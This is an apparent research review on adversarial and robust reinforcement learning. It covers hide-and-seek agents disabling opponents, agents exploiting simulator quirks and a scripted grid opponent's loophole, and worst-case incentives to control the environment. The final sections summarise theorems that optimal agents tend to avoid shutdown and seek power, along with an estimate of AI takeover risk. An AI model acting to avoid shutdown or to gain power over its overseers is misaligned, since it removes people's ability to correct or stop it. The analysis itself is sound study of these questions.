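Suppose the robot in the wind game can also walk carefully, which earns 0.5 in either wind. If it trains against one adversary that always blows from the same side, leaning the right way earns 1, so it never learns to walk carefully. If it trains against two adversaries that blow from opposite sides, each in half the runs, leaning either way earns 0 on average. Walking carefully is then the best policy, and it guarantees 0.5, compared with 0 for the coin toss.

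If a single adversary pushed north or south at random at every step, its pushes would roughly cancel out over a run, and it would not have this effect. Vinitsky and colleagues point out that standard policy networks randomise in this way, so one such network can't represent a steady wind that might come from either side.

The method trains the agent against a population of adversaries and picks one at random for each run. The adversaries start from different random parameters, but nothing else forces them to differ. If all the adversaries learned to blow from the south, the robot would go back to leaning south.

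Vinitsky and colleagues tested the method on three simulated bodies with ten random seeds. The table shows the average reward, with no adversary present, on eight versions of each body with unusual combinations of friction.

| Training | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 472 | 5592 | 2908 |
| One adversary | 913 | 5664 | 3206 |
| Three adversaries | 1598 | 6046 | 3272 |
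| Five adversaries | 1565 | 6406 | 3203 |
| Domain randomization | 1636 | 3656 | 3613 |

Training against three adversaries worked much better than training against one on Hopper, slightly better on HalfCheetah and about the same on Ant. On Hopper, using more than three adversaries didn't improve results further, possibly because the total amount of training was fixed, so each adversary in a larger population had less practice.

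Vinitsky and colleagues also swapped adversaries between training runs. Agents trained against one adversary did well against their own but very badly against those from other runs. Agents trained against three did well against both their own adversaries and those from other runs. This is good evidence that the agents trained against a single adversary had learned narrow habits, but weaker evidence that the others were robust, because the swapped adversaries had learned to beat different agents.

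In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) trained agents against populations of opponents in two simple games, froze the agents, and then trained new adversaries against each one. In one of the games, Laser Tag, two players on a grid score points by hitting each other with a beam. An adversary in this game needed almost twice as much training to beat an agent that had faced 80 opponents as to beat one trained by self-play. But training all those opponents took about 80 times as much computation, and adversaries that kept training still overtook the agent on average.

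In the longer attacks, adversaries that kept training against the self-play agents surprisingly did worse on average after 20 million steps, so by the end the self-play agents looked more robust than the population-trained ones. Czempin and Gleave suspect that training these adversaries was unstable. If so, the self-play agents' late success was due more to problems in the adversaries' training than to the agents' own robustness.

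In the second game, Simple Push, one player tries to work out from the other's movements which of two landmarks is the real target. Training against two opponents protected the agent as well as training against sixteen, perhaps because the game has only a few basic strategies. The number of adversaries an agent needs may therefore depend on how many different ways there are to beat it, rather than on how complicated its body or surroundings are.

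Dong and colleagues, whose method ROLAH averages over the worst few adversaries, give a theoretical reason for using a group. If every possible adversary is close to one in the group, the worst return against the group is close to the true worst case. Their theorem gives only a minimum size for such a group, so it does not establish their conclusion that the number needed grows only in proportion to the precision required. If adversaries can differ in many independent ways, covering them all may take far more. The Go results suggest this matters in practice, since nine rounds of attacks left many versions of one basic strategy uncovered.

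### Testing with new adversaries

To test robustness fairly, researchers freeze the agent and train new adversaries against it. Even then, a high score may only mean that the adversaries were badly trained. In Tseng and colleagues' nine-round experiment, the fifth, sixth and eighth adversaries did relatively poorly, which made their victims look robust. The ninth adversary, which trained for longer, beat all three victims.

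Adversaries also need tuning for the particular agent under test. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) describes an experiment with six defences and 432 versions of one attack method, each with different training settings. There was little overlap between the strongest 5 per cent of attackers for each defence. Attack settings that work well against an older defence can therefore be weak against a new one, making the new defence look like an improvement even if it isn't.

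A match between two agents shows which is stronger against the other, but not which is harder to exploit. The method in *GARIP* (2026) keeps an agent close to a running average of its past policies during self-play. In a coin-collecting game, a newly trained opponent scored −11.29 against this agent and 7.83 against one kept close to a fixed policy. In board games, though, an agent trained by plain self-play beat the GARIP agent by 59 per cent to 40.

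Given these findings, the scores under attack that Dong and colleagues and Belaire and colleagues reported are relatively strong evidence, because both groups trained adversaries against each finished agent. Pinto and colleagues' tests with altered masses and friction don't show how their walkers would fare against a new adversary.

A robot trained against an adversary that pushes it may stay in a corner because no push can topple it there, or because the adversary never learned to push there. If a newly trained adversary can topple the robot in the corner, the robot had learned only its old opponent's habits, and further training against the new adversary would probably make it leave the corner.

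Spooner and Savani's market maker is a rare case where we don't need to test the agent against a new adversary to tell whether it has learned only the habits of its training opponent, because the payoff formula holds for every adversary that sets the drift.

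## Disabling the adversary in advance

Spooner and Savani's market maker makes the drift adversary harmless by holding few shares, but the adversary can still choose any drift between −5 and 5. To disable this adversary, the market maker would have to narrow that range. Trained agents have done comparable things in games, for example by removing objects their opponents needed. The experiments in robust reinforcement learning include no clear example of this.

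### A test for real cases

An agent disables the adversary in advance if its act meets three conditions:

1. The agent acts before the attack.
2. The act leaves the adversary with fewer or weaker options later.
3. The act would not pay if there were no adversary.

A robot doesn't disable its adversary by getting up after a push or by bracing for one. Getting up only repairs the damage, and bracing leaves the push as strong as before.

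We also have to exclude acts that an agent would choose even if it ignored the worst case. In the milk shop example, signing the school's contract counts only if the rebate is between £8 and £20 a day, because a shopkeeper who ignores the worst case would also sign if the rebate were less than £8.

Researchers can sometimes tell from the rules of a game whether an action would benefit an agent without the adversary. Otherwise, they have to train a second agent in the same way but without the adversary, and check whether it takes the same action.

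### Hide-and-seek

The best-known example is the simulated game of hide-and-seek in *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019). One to three hiders train against one to three seekers in an arena with random walls, three to nine movable boxes and two ramps. An agent can move, grab a nearby object, or lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

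A game lasts 240 steps. During the first 40 per cent, the seekers can't move and nobody earns any reward. After that, the hiders gain 1 at each step when they are all out of sight and lose 1 when a seeker can see any of them. The seekers receive the opposite. Agents are also penalized for straying too far outside the arena, but they get no reward for touching or moving objects.

The two teams learned by playing against each other, and each new strategy gave the other team a reason to change its own.

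| Episodes of training | New behaviour |
|---|---|
| Start | Hiders run away and seekers chase them |
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them in place |
| About 100 million | Seekers drag ramps to the shelters and climb in |
| About 110 million | Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them before building a shelter |
| About 380 million | Seekers climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the shelter |
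| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes before building a shelter |

Riding a box works because of a quirk in the simulation. Agents can push themselves along even when they aren't touching the ground, and a box they are holding moves with them.

Locking the ramps away meets all three conditions. The hiders do it while the seekers can't move, and it stops the seekers from bringing a ramp to the shelter. If there were no seekers, the hiders would never be seen and would earn the maximum reward wherever the ramps were. The same is true of locking boxes that aren't part of the shelter. Sheltering combines disabling the adversary with retreat, because the hiders first block the seekers' view and then stay where they are hard to see.

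These measures didn't make the hiders completely safe. Seekers could still climb a locked ramp, which is how they got onto the boxes. During the preparation phase, teams of two hiders locked 25 per cent more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36 per cent more. One or two hiders often ran out of time before locking every box, and the hiders' reward kept falling even after they had learned this defence.

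In a simpler arena with one room in a corner, agents could lock boxes but not ramps. The hiders still learned to keep the ramp from the seekers, by pulling it into the room and then blocking the doors with boxes.

Whether agents learn to disable the adversary in advance depends on the variety of the training games. When the researchers removed the walls and put only one agent on each team, training did not progress past two stages. With random starting positions, the hiders in these games ran away and used boxes as movable shields.

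### Trapping the seekers

In another version of the game, Baker and colleagues had the hiders protect 50 pieces of food. The seekers gained 3 points for each piece they collected, and the hiders lost 3. Only the hiders could move during the first half of the game's 200 steps, and they couldn't move during the last 60.

The hiders pushed the motionless seekers into a corner and walled them in with long boxes, although the researchers had expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Two hiders pushed while the third followed at a distance, then brought a box once the others were out of the way. Walling in the seekers is an even clearer case of disabling an adversary than locking the ramps, because the seekers could no longer reach the food.

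Hiders still learned the strategy under several changes to the rules. The original game penalised them for standing near the outer wall after the preparation phase. Without this penalty, they learned to trap the seekers in half the training time, and one hider stayed inside the trap with them. When the penalty applied throughout the game, the hiders learned to stay away from the wall and push the seekers with a long box, but this took twice as much training as in the original game.

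Two other versions rewarded the hiders for eating as well as for staying out of sight, and let them eat only while all of them were hidden. When the food stayed in one place, the hiders locked the ramps away, built a fort around the food and ate inside it. The hiders had a task besides avoiding the seekers, as a robot in robust training does, but they still disabled the seekers first.

In the other version, each piece of food disappeared when eaten, and a new one appeared somewhere in a central square. When the sides of the square were a fifth as long as the arena's, the hiders learned to build a fort around the whole square. When they were slightly longer, a quarter of the arena's, the hiders ignored the food and built a small shelter for themselves. We can't tell whether a fort around the larger square was impractical or the hiders just failed to learn how to build it.

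### How far hide-and-seek carries over

The seekers are rivals with goals of their own, and restricting a rival's options is often just good play. Most strong moves in Go do this. The hiders in the main game have nothing to do except avoid the seekers, so almost nothing they do to the ramps and boxes would benefit them without an adversary. The versions with food are therefore better evidence about agents that have another task.

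The rules also make preparation unusually easy. The hiders have 96 steps to move ramps and boxes without interference or lost reward, and only they can undo their locks. By contrast, Pinto and colleagues' walker can earn reward and be pushed by its adversary from the first step, so it would lose reward by stopping to prepare and would have no time free from interference.

Hide-and-seek thus shows that agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning can learn to disable an opponent without being explicitly rewarded for it. The agents needed tens of millions of episodes to learn to build even their first shelters, and the experiment doesn't show whether they would learn to prepare if preparing reduced their reward.

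### Adversarial Surprise

In *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* (Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues, 2021), two opposing policies take turns controlling the same agent. The Explore policy is trained to leave the agent in surprising situations, and the Control policy is trained to return it to predictable ones.

A statistical model estimates how likely each observation is, given what the agent has seen so far in the episode. The surprise of an observation with estimated probability p is −ln p, so a probability of 0.5 gives a surprise of 0.7 and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The Control policy gets more reward when surprise is lower during the second half of its turn, and the Explore policy gets the negative of that reward.

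This game is closer to robust reinforcement learning than hide-and-seek is. Like Tessler and colleagues' takeover adversary, Explore can do harm only through the agent's own actions. The main difference is that the takeover adversary takes over at random for single steps, whereas Explore acts for many steps in a row.

The clearest result comes from a small grid world with two rooms. One room is full of randomly changing objects, the other is quiet, and a door connects them. The agent starts in the noisy room with the door open. Control acts for 32 steps, then Explore for 32, then Control for another 32. Training went through three stages:

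1. Control learned to find the door and go to the quiet room.
2. Explore learned to go back to the noisy room and stand as far as possible from the door, so that Control couldn't return before the surprise began to count.
3. Control learned to shut the agent in the quiet room during its first turn, which made it harder for Explore to get back.

Shutting the door meets the three conditions. Control shuts it before Explore's turn, and this limits where Explore can take the agent in 32 steps. Without Explore, the agent could stay in the quiet room with the door open. This last point is an inference from the rules, and training a matched agent without Explore would be a stronger check.

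A second environment includes such a check. The agent could press a switch to stop lights from flashing. Agents trained with Adversarial Surprise learned to press it, but agents trained with SMiRL, an earlier method that minimises surprise without an adversary, pressed it about as often. Pressing the switch is therefore rewarded even without an adversary, so we can't count it as disabling one.

In a variant, Fickinger and colleagues cleared the model's memory after each pair of turns, and the agent pressed the switch more often than the SMiRL agent. They attribute this to the change in memory, which removed the reward for returning to familiar sights and made reducing the surprise immediately more urgent. The comparison with SMiRL therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the adversary.

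In the other environments, they describe the behaviour of the whole agent without separating the two policies.

| Environment | What the agent learned | Does it disable Explore? |
|---|---|---|
| Four rooms, some of them noisy | Visit every room over the course of training | No |
| Freeway, a video game | Cross a busy road | No |
| Space Invaders, Berzerk and Assault | Shoot enemies | Unclear |
| Doom | Avoid bullets and shoot enemies | Unclear |

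Shooting an enemy removes a source of surprise that Explore could use later. But enemies cause surprise even without Explore, so an agent that only minimised surprise might shoot them too. SMiRL's agents often hid from enemies instead. They scored lower than Adversarial Surprise's agents in every game except Freeway, but we can't infer from the scores why Adversarial Surprise's agents fired.

Fickinger and colleagues plotted the best three of six training runs for each method, so their results are good evidence that a policy can learn to disable an adversary that shares its body, but weak evidence of how often this happens.

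### Cutting lines in a power grid

In power-grid control, the agent has to keep electricity flowing to every consumer while an adversary changes how the system works. When a line fails, its power shifts to other lines. If one of those stays overloaded for too long, it disconnects too, and the failures can spread and cause a blackout.

Operators traditionally follow the N−1 principle, which requires the grid to keep working after the loss of any single line or power plant. An agent can prepare for such a loss by changing how lines connect at substations or by moving production between power plants. It can also wait for the loss and then use the same actions to repair the damage.

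Since 2019, a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network has tested agents on simulated grids. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2020 competition, in which one track included an opponent that disconnected lines. The opponent followed a script that cut one of ten lines for four hours, once in every 24 hours at a random time, and was more likely to choose a line carrying more than its usual load.

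The organisers had to limit the opponent because an unrestricted one could always win, for example by cutting every line to one consumer (*Opponent Modeling*, Grid2Op simulator documentation). Omnes, Marot and Donnot (2020), in *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems*, also considered training an opponent, but did not try it because they would have needed a range of reliable agents for it to train against.

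### Did the agents prepare?

To test directly for preparation, Omnes and colleagues ran the trained agents for simulated weeks without the opponent. At every step, they simulated the loss of each of the ten lines and checked whether any other line would overload before the agent could respond. In the resulting score, the most dangerous fifth of the disconnections carried 95 per cent of the weight.

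The agent from Baidu, which won the competition, was clearly better prepared than the others. For each of the ten lines, disconnecting it was less likely to cause an overload than under a simple baseline that only reconnected lines. The second- and third-placed agents were about as well prepared as that baseline, although they scored far higher in the competition. Omnes and colleagues think these two mostly relied on repairing the damage after an attack.

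The table gives the competition scores. A score of 0 matches an agent that does nothing, and 80 means completing the week without a blackout. The two competitions were otherwise much the same.

| Agent | Opponent available in training? | Score without opponent | Score with opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu, 2020 winner | Yes | 71.21 | 61.05 |
| Huawei, second place | Yes | 63.97 | 52.42 |
| lujixiang, third place | Yes | 73.73 | 45.00 |
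| Baidu, earlier agent | No | 58.21 | 19.10 |
| Reconnects lines only | – | 25.75 | 10.76 |

Baidu's winning agent meets the condition on timing, because it had arranged the grid well before any line failed. It is a borderline case of weakening the opponent's options, since the opponent could still cut all ten lines but each cut did less harm.

The agent probably doesn't meet the remaining condition, because spreading the load more evenly also protects a grid from ordinary peaks in demand. The winning agent beat Baidu's earlier agent by 13 points even without an opponent, so its way of running the grid also worked well without attacks. But the two agents also used different training methods, so researchers would have to train the same agent with and without the opponent to find out what the opponent contributed.

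All three leading teams could train against the opponent, but only one agent stood out, so such training was evidently not enough to produce this preparation. Baidu also used an evolutionary method, which makes random changes to a network and keeps the ones that work. According to Marot and colleagues, this raised its score by ten points shortly before the deadline.

The winning agent may not have taken separate steps to prepare. Marot and colleagues report that all the leading teams used hand-written rules, such as doing nothing while no line was near its limit, so the agent's preparation probably came from the layouts it chose when lines were already heavily loaded.

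Even this agent did some of its most impressive work after an attack. In one scenario, the opponent cut a major line at six in the morning. The agent took 20 actions over the next four hours, some of them in sequences too complex for human operators to plan, and kept the grid running as demand rose. It then failed after another attack that Marot and colleagues think a person could probably have handled.

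### Later agents mostly wait for trouble

*Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (2021) trained an attacking policy and then retrained a grid agent against it. In one example, the retrained agent had spread the load better by the first step shown. With the original agent, one line was already overloaded at that step, and a blackout followed soon after the sixth. The retrained agent may have been preparing for attacks, but relieving an overloaded line helps whether or not anyone attacks.

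The organisers of the 2021 competition kept the opponent scripted but made its attacks harder to predict, to keep agents from learning its attack pattern and adapting to it (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021, *Learning to run a power network with trust*). Attacks came about once a day on average, with no fixed number per day, and lasted between two and eight hours.

The best agent in that competition planned up to four actions ahead to relieve overloads, but did not account for uncertain events such as new attacks. The second-best agent chose actions one at a time from a prepared list. In several scenarios, both failed soon after losing a high-voltage line. They seem to have been better at repairing damage than at preparing for it.

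Many later agents are reactive by design. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (Dorfer, Fuxjäger and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that won a 2022 competition. The agent searches through possible sequences of actions only when a line is near or over its limit. At other times, a fixed rule returns the grid to its default layout, which the researchers found to be fairly resilient. This rule does prepare the grid, but the designers wrote it rather than having the agent learn it.

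*Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Peter and Korkali, 2024) describes an agent that faced a scripted opponent that could cut heavily loaded lines at every step. The agent earned reward for doing nothing and lost reward for most actions. A separate emergency policy took over only when the load on a line passed a threshold. This design discourages preparation in quiet periods, because preparing would immediately reduce the agent's reward.

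Other recent experiments give agents little chance to show that they can prepare. The opponent in *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) cuts lines at random from a fixed list, and the simulator restores each line automatically. The survey *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes tests in which agents trained with PPO on a small grid with an opponent completed no episodes and survived for only about 5 per cent of the steps, whatever the settings. We can learn little from such early failures about whether training teaches agents to prepare.

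### Leaving a line disconnected to prevent attacks

The clearest case of disabling a grid opponent dates from November 2026 and was designed by people. In *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*, Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues (2026) built a controller for a competition with a simulated grid of 186 lines. A scripted opponent could attack 22 of these lines, divided among three regions.

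The opponent's script had a loophole. When an attack was due, the script first checked whether every attackable line in the region was working. If any line was out of service, it cancelled the attack, then cancelled another scheduled attack at each following step until none were left or the line was working again. Attacks were due about every 32 hours, or about five a week in each region, so one disconnected line could cancel a week's attacks in less than half an hour.

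The controller disconnects one line in each region and keeps it out of service. The researchers chose lines whose loss would put the least extra load on the rest of the grid. They then compared the full controller with a version that didn't disconnect these lines, using the same 764 scenarios.

| Controller | Attacks carried out | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnects one line per region | 62 | 706 |
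| Doesn't disconnect these lines | 2,378 | 679 |

The controller prevented about 97 per cent of the attacks, but completed only 4 per cent more scenarios than the other version. It completed 60 that the other version failed, and failed 33 that the other completed. Disconnecting a line to prevent an attack also removes spare capacity.

The controller prevents the attack by disconnecting a power line first. This probably wouldn't help without the opponent, because it leaves the grid with fewer routes for power. Disconnecting a line can sometimes relieve an overload, but a separate part of the controller already did this when useful, and removing that part made no detectable difference. Testing the full controller without attacks would show whether the disconnections help only when there is an opponent.

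The trick disables the simulated adversary but wouldn't make a real grid safer. A storm can bring down a line even when another is already out. Krame Kadurha and colleagues also point out that an attacker able to choose another target could exploit the missing line.

No learning algorithm discovered this trick. The researchers had tried learned components in three parts of earlier versions, but none brought a detectable improvement. Still, an agent rewarded for keeping the grid running might learn by trial and error to leave broken lines alone, without any information about the opponent's script. A controller that did nothing faced 1,226 attacks and completed 152 scenarios. One that only reconnected lines faced 3,513 attacks, since each repair opened its region to attack again, and completed 92 scenarios.

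### No clear case in robust reinforcement learning

Robust reinforcement learning, in the strict sense, trains an agent against an adversary that disturbs the dynamics and stands in for uncertainty about the environment. Pinto and colleagues, Tessler and colleagues, Lee and Lee, and Zhang, Cao and colleagues all trained such agents in well-known experiments, but none of them reports an agent that learned to reduce its adversary's options in advance. There may be an example elsewhere in this large literature.

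This is weak evidence that worst-case training discourages such behaviour, because most of the agents had no way to disable their adversaries. The designers had fixed the adversary's maximum force or its chance of taking over. A walking figure with no objects around it can change its posture or speed, but it cannot lower the cap on the adversary's force.

Agents also have no chance to disable in advance an adversary that designs the whole environment. Dennis and colleagues' adversary finishes each maze before the agent takes its first step, so the agent can't prevent it from placing a wall.

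The door in Adversarial Surprise comes closest to letting an agent disable its adversary in advance. The adversary, Explore, acts by taking control of the agent, and the agent can change the room so that these takeovers have less effect. But the agent is rewarded for predictable observations rather than for an outside task, and Explore seeks surprise instead of representing an error in a physical model.

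Researchers could test this directly by training robots to carry parcels along a corridor with an open window. The adversary would control the wind, but only while the window was open, and closing it would take time away from the deliveries. They would train one group of robots against the adversary, another in random wind and a third in still air, then count how often each group closed the window. They would need to set how long closing the window takes so that doing it is worthwhile against the worst wind but not in typical wind.

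## When worst-case training rewards control over the environment

The robot on the ledge could only take the risk or retreat to the path. If it can also make the ledge safer, we can calculate when a worst-case planner gives up reward to gain that control and an ordinary planner does not.

### A barrier beside the ledge

As before, the path is worth 10, and the ledge is worth 16.95 if the fall probability p is 0.02 and 7.14 if it is 0.2. Now suppose the robot can spend one step, which earns no reward, building a barrier that keeps p at 0.02 from then on. The robot reaches the safer ledge one step late, so building is worth 0.9 × 16.95 = 15.25.

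| The robot plans for | Ledge | Path | Barrier, then ledge | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.02 | 16.95 | 10 | 15.25 | Ledge |
| Any p up to 0.2 | 7.14 | 10 | 15.25 | Barrier |

The ordinary robot walks the ledge at once, because in its model building the barrier takes a step and changes nothing. The robust robot builds the barrier first, and would take up to five unrewarded steps to do so, since 0.9⁵ × 16.95 is still just over 10.

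Building a barrier becomes worthwhile at a much lower risk than retreating to the path does. The barrier beats the unprotected ledge once the worst-case p exceeds 0.035, while the path beats the ledge only above 0.111. If the limit is 0.05, a robust robot without building materials behaves exactly like an ordinary one, but the same robot with materials puts up a barrier. Tests in an empty environment can therefore miss an agent's incentive to control its surroundings.

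The robot also needs enough time to benefit from building. The robust robot builds when it has five or more steps left, and otherwise walks the ledge unprotected.

### Is the adversary the reason?

An ordinary robot that knows p is 0.2 faces the same choice between 7.14, 10 and 15.25, and it also builds the barrier. A hazard is therefore enough to motivate building the barrier, even without an adversary.

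Worst-case planning changes the robot's decision when the hazard is possible but unlikely. Suppose p is either 0.02 or 0.2, and the robot can't find out which in advance. A robot that maximises its average return builds the barrier only if the chance of the higher value is above 17 per cent. A worst-case robot builds it however small that chance is, as long as its uncertainty set includes 0.2. If the chance is 1 per cent, the worst-case robot still builds the barrier, which lowers its average return from 16.85 to 15.25.

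### Sabotage and weak barriers

The adversary may be able to interfere with construction. Let each attempt succeed with probability s, and let the robot try again after a failure. The value B of building until it succeeds satisfies

B = 0.9[s × 16.95 + (1 − s)B], so B = 15.25s / (0.1 + 0.9s).

At s = 0.5, building is worth 13.87. Its value falls to 10 at s = 0.16, and for smaller s the robot does better to retreat to the path. If the adversary can still raise p behind the barrier, building beats the path only when the worst-case p there is below 0.089.

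### Four conditions for a control incentive

A worst-case agent learns to pay for control only if four conditions hold:

1. The agent has an action that lowers the adversary's later leverage by enough to justify the cost.
2. The state records that the agent has taken the action.
3. The action works well enough even in the worst case.
4. Training leads the agent to try the action often enough to learn that it pays.

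Many uncertainty sets fail the first condition by design. For instance, if Kumar and colleagues' sets have the same radius everywhere, the agent gains no protection by moving to a different state or changing its current one.

The second condition is easy to meet in theory. With a rectangular set of the kind Grand-Clément and colleagues describe, a designer can treat "ledge with barrier" and "ledge without barrier" as different states with different sets, and the usual robust Bellman equation then applies. But if the designer uses one state for both, the adversary can choose p = 0.2 even behind the barrier. Building then wastes a step and the robot ends up on the path, for a total of 9. Recording every change also requires many more states, because each possible barrier doubles the number of states and ten barriers multiply it by 1,024.

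Exploration is a problem for learning agents but not for exact planners. A robot that chooses at random among walking the ledge, taking the path and building has one chance in 243 of building for five steps in a row. A five-step barrier that brings no benefit until it is finished would therefore rarely appear in early training. The adversary also has to learn to raise p on the ledge, because otherwise the barrier makes no difference during training.

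### Which experiments meet the conditions

| Environment | How the agent could lower later leverage | Condition that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated walkers and pendulums | It has nothing to build or move | 1 |
| Spooner and Savani's market | The designers fix the range of drifts | 1 |
| Mazes built by an adversary | The adversary finishes before the agent moves | 1 |
| Power grids with a scripted opponent | Leave a line disconnected | Often 4, because many agents act only near an overload |
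| Adversarial Surprise, two rooms | Shut the door | None |
| Hide-and-seek | Lock away ramps and boxes | None |

The two environments that meet all four conditions are also the ones where agents clearly learned to disable an opponent. Neither involves robust reinforcement learning in the strict sense, and benchmarks outside the table may differ.

In the takeover game that Tessler and colleagues studied, the adversary's strength α is the same in every state. The agent may still have an incentive to control its environment, because it may be able to make its own worst action less harmful. In the earlier example of a robot beside an edge, a railing that raised the value of the worst action from 0 to 8 would cut the penalty from 1 to 0.2.

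Designers could also make α depend on the state. A switch that lowered α from 0.1 to 0.01 would cut the same robot's penalty from 1 to 0.1 without a railing. An experiment with such a switch would test for control incentives more directly than the usual walking tasks.

### Planning with uncertainty sets that decisions can change

In robust optimisation, a planner usually makes one decision that must do well for all the data in an uncertainty set. In *Optimization under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty*, Nohadani and Sharma (2016) let the decision change the set. They call deliberate attempts to shrink the set "proactive uncertainty control".

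Their example is a road network in which a traveller wants the shortest route from A to B. Damage can make any road up to 50 per cent longer, but the total damage can't exceed the equivalent of one road at its maximum. The planner may strengthen one road, so that damage can lengthen it by at most 10 per cent.

| Planner | Route | Normal length | Worst-case length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores damage | A–C–B | 95.0 | 127.0 |
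| Plans for the worst | A–E–F–G–H–B | 97.4 | 110.15 |
| Plans for the worst and strengthens C–B | A–E–C–B | 95.3 | 108.1 |

The road from C to B is 64 units long, so damage there does the most harm. A worst-case planner that can't strengthen roads avoids it and takes a detour of short roads. When the planner can strengthen one road, it chooses C–B and uses it. The robot on the ledge follows the same pattern, building a barrier if it can and retreating otherwise. Being able to strengthen a road also makes the plan less conservative, since the normal length falls from 97.4 to 95.3.

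Strengthening the road is worth at most 110.15 − 108.1 = 2.05 units of length to the worst-case planner. Nohadani and Sharma also studied planners that minimise the average length when every road's damage is uniformly random. Under that assumption, the best route in this small network averages 118.75 units without strengthening and 105.95 with it. Strengthening is therefore worth up to 12.8 units to the averaging planner, about six times as much.

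The comparison is uneven because random damage can affect every road at once, while the adversary can do only a limited total amount of damage. It is still a clear counterexample to the claim that worst-case planners always value control more. How much a planner values control depends on how much harm it expects and how much of that harm the control would prevent.

In larger tests on random networks, the planners strengthened only some of the roads on their route, and none once the cost of strengthening was high enough. With 30 junctions and an adversary that could fully damage 12 roads, strengthening stopped improving the average result once it cost about 4 per road, on a map 100 units wide.

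Nohadani and Sharma prove that letting decisions change the set makes even simple linear problems NP-complete, whereas the same problems with a fixed set are tractable. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Decision Dependent Ambiguity Sets* (2018) extends the approach to sets of probability distributions that depend on the decision.

### Switching off power lines before a wildfire

*A Markov Decision Process Framework for Enhancing Power System Resilience during Wildfires* (Zhao, Raut and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea over time, using a robust MDP in which an operator can disconnect power lines as a fire approaches. A line in the fire zone is more likely to fail when it carries more power. The adversary chooses a low, medium or high estimate of this effect, so its influence on a line's chance of failure is proportional to the power the line carries, and is zero if the line carries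 none.

The researchers compared this planner with one that ignored the effect of power flow on failures, then tested both in simulations that included it. The table gives results for a 54-node network over 20 hours.

| Planner | Average cost | Cost in the worst 5% of runs | Lines that failed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts for power flow | $357 | $1,822 | 1.67 |
| Ignores power flow | $500 | $2,000 | 2.70 |

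The average cost fell by 29 per cent, but the cost in the worst runs fell by only 9 per cent. Both planners spent about $17 on switching, so the saving came from using the network more carefully, not from switching more often.

This is good evidence that a planner gains by understanding how its actions affect a hazard. It provides little evidence about worst-case planning, because Zhao and colleagues did not test a planner that accounted for power flow but minimised the average cost. Disconnecting a line also combines control with retreat, since it makes the line less likely to fail but the operator has to stop using it.

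### From barriers to power

Some philosophers and AI researchers make a broader claim, which is that power helps with almost any goal, so capable agents will tend to seek it. The best-known formal support comes from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They define the power of a state s as

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)],

where R(s) is the reward in s, V(s) is the best return the agent can get from s, and the average runs over many possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward the agent gets just for being there, and the factor in front turns the rest into a reward per step.

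Suppose an agent can shut itself down or enter a room with two places where it can stay forever. Let the reward in each state be a random number between 0 and 1. If the agent shuts down, its power is ½, the average of one random number. In the room, it can pick the better of the two places, so its power is ⅔, the average of the larger of two random numbers.

Turner and colleagues prove that such differences affect what is optimal for most reward functions. For example, there are six ways to assign rewards of 3, 2 and 1 per step to shutdown and the two places in the room. A very patient agent prefers shutdown only in the two cases where shutdown has the reward of 3, and enters the room in the other four. The general theorem covers any rewards, and it implies that avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions when agents maximise long-run average reward.

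Turner and colleagues also conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They don't prove this, and they write that they do not yet formally understand when or why seeking power in their sense would disempower other agents.

### Do the theorems cover worst-case agents?

The proofs compare reward functions by swapping rewards between states while the transition probabilities stay the same. In a robust MDP, the worst-case probabilities can change when the rewards do, so the proofs don't apply directly.

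The result can reverse if an adversary decides which of the two places in the room the agent ends up in. Having two places then doesn't help the agent, because it can count only on the lower of the two rewards. If shutdown has a reward of 3 or 2, the room guarantees less, so the agent shuts itself down in four of the six cases and enters the room in only two. With random rewards, the room now guarantees ⅓ on average, less than the ½ from shutdown.

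If the agent can use a lock that stops the adversary from interfering, and using it carries only a small penalty, the patient agent again enters the room in four of the six cases and uses the lock in all four. An ordinary agent that expects no interference enters the room in the same four cases but does not use the lock. Worst-case planning can therefore make an agent accept a penalty to stop an adversary from controlling its options, but it does not generally make the agent seek more options.

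A later paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), covers agents that are not optimal. It considers any decision procedure whose choices we can redirect by changing a parameter, such as its reward function. For most settings of the parameter, such a procedure ends up in the larger set of outcomes. This result does not cover a procedure that always makes the same choice. Whether an agent plans for the worst case does not determine whether the result applies to it. In the room without a lock, changing the rewards changes the agent's choice, but most reward assignments lead to shutdown, the smaller set of outcomes.

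### Robust plans without control of resources

*Robustness and Resource Control* (Levinstein and Rushing, 2023) comes closest of any published argument to linking robustness with power. It distinguishes three meanings of power: controlling resources that matter to people, being able to reach a fixed goal in varied circumstances, and being well placed to reach many different goals.

Levinstein and Rushing argue that capable agents with distant goals need plans that are "robust to an uncooperative world", so they will seek the ability to reach those goals in varied circumstances. For example, a traveller with money for a taxi can still reach the airport if the bus breaks down, and a chess player who controls the centre of the board is ready for many possible replies.

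Levinstein and Rushing do not conclude that such an agent will try to control resources. An investor can guard against a crash by holding many different shares, without controlling any company. They imagine an AI that wants to calculate digits of π. It might seize chip factories, or it might judge that a healthy economy would produce and improve chips more reliably. They estimate a 25 per cent chance that an advanced AI system would seek power in a way that threatens humanity's existence.

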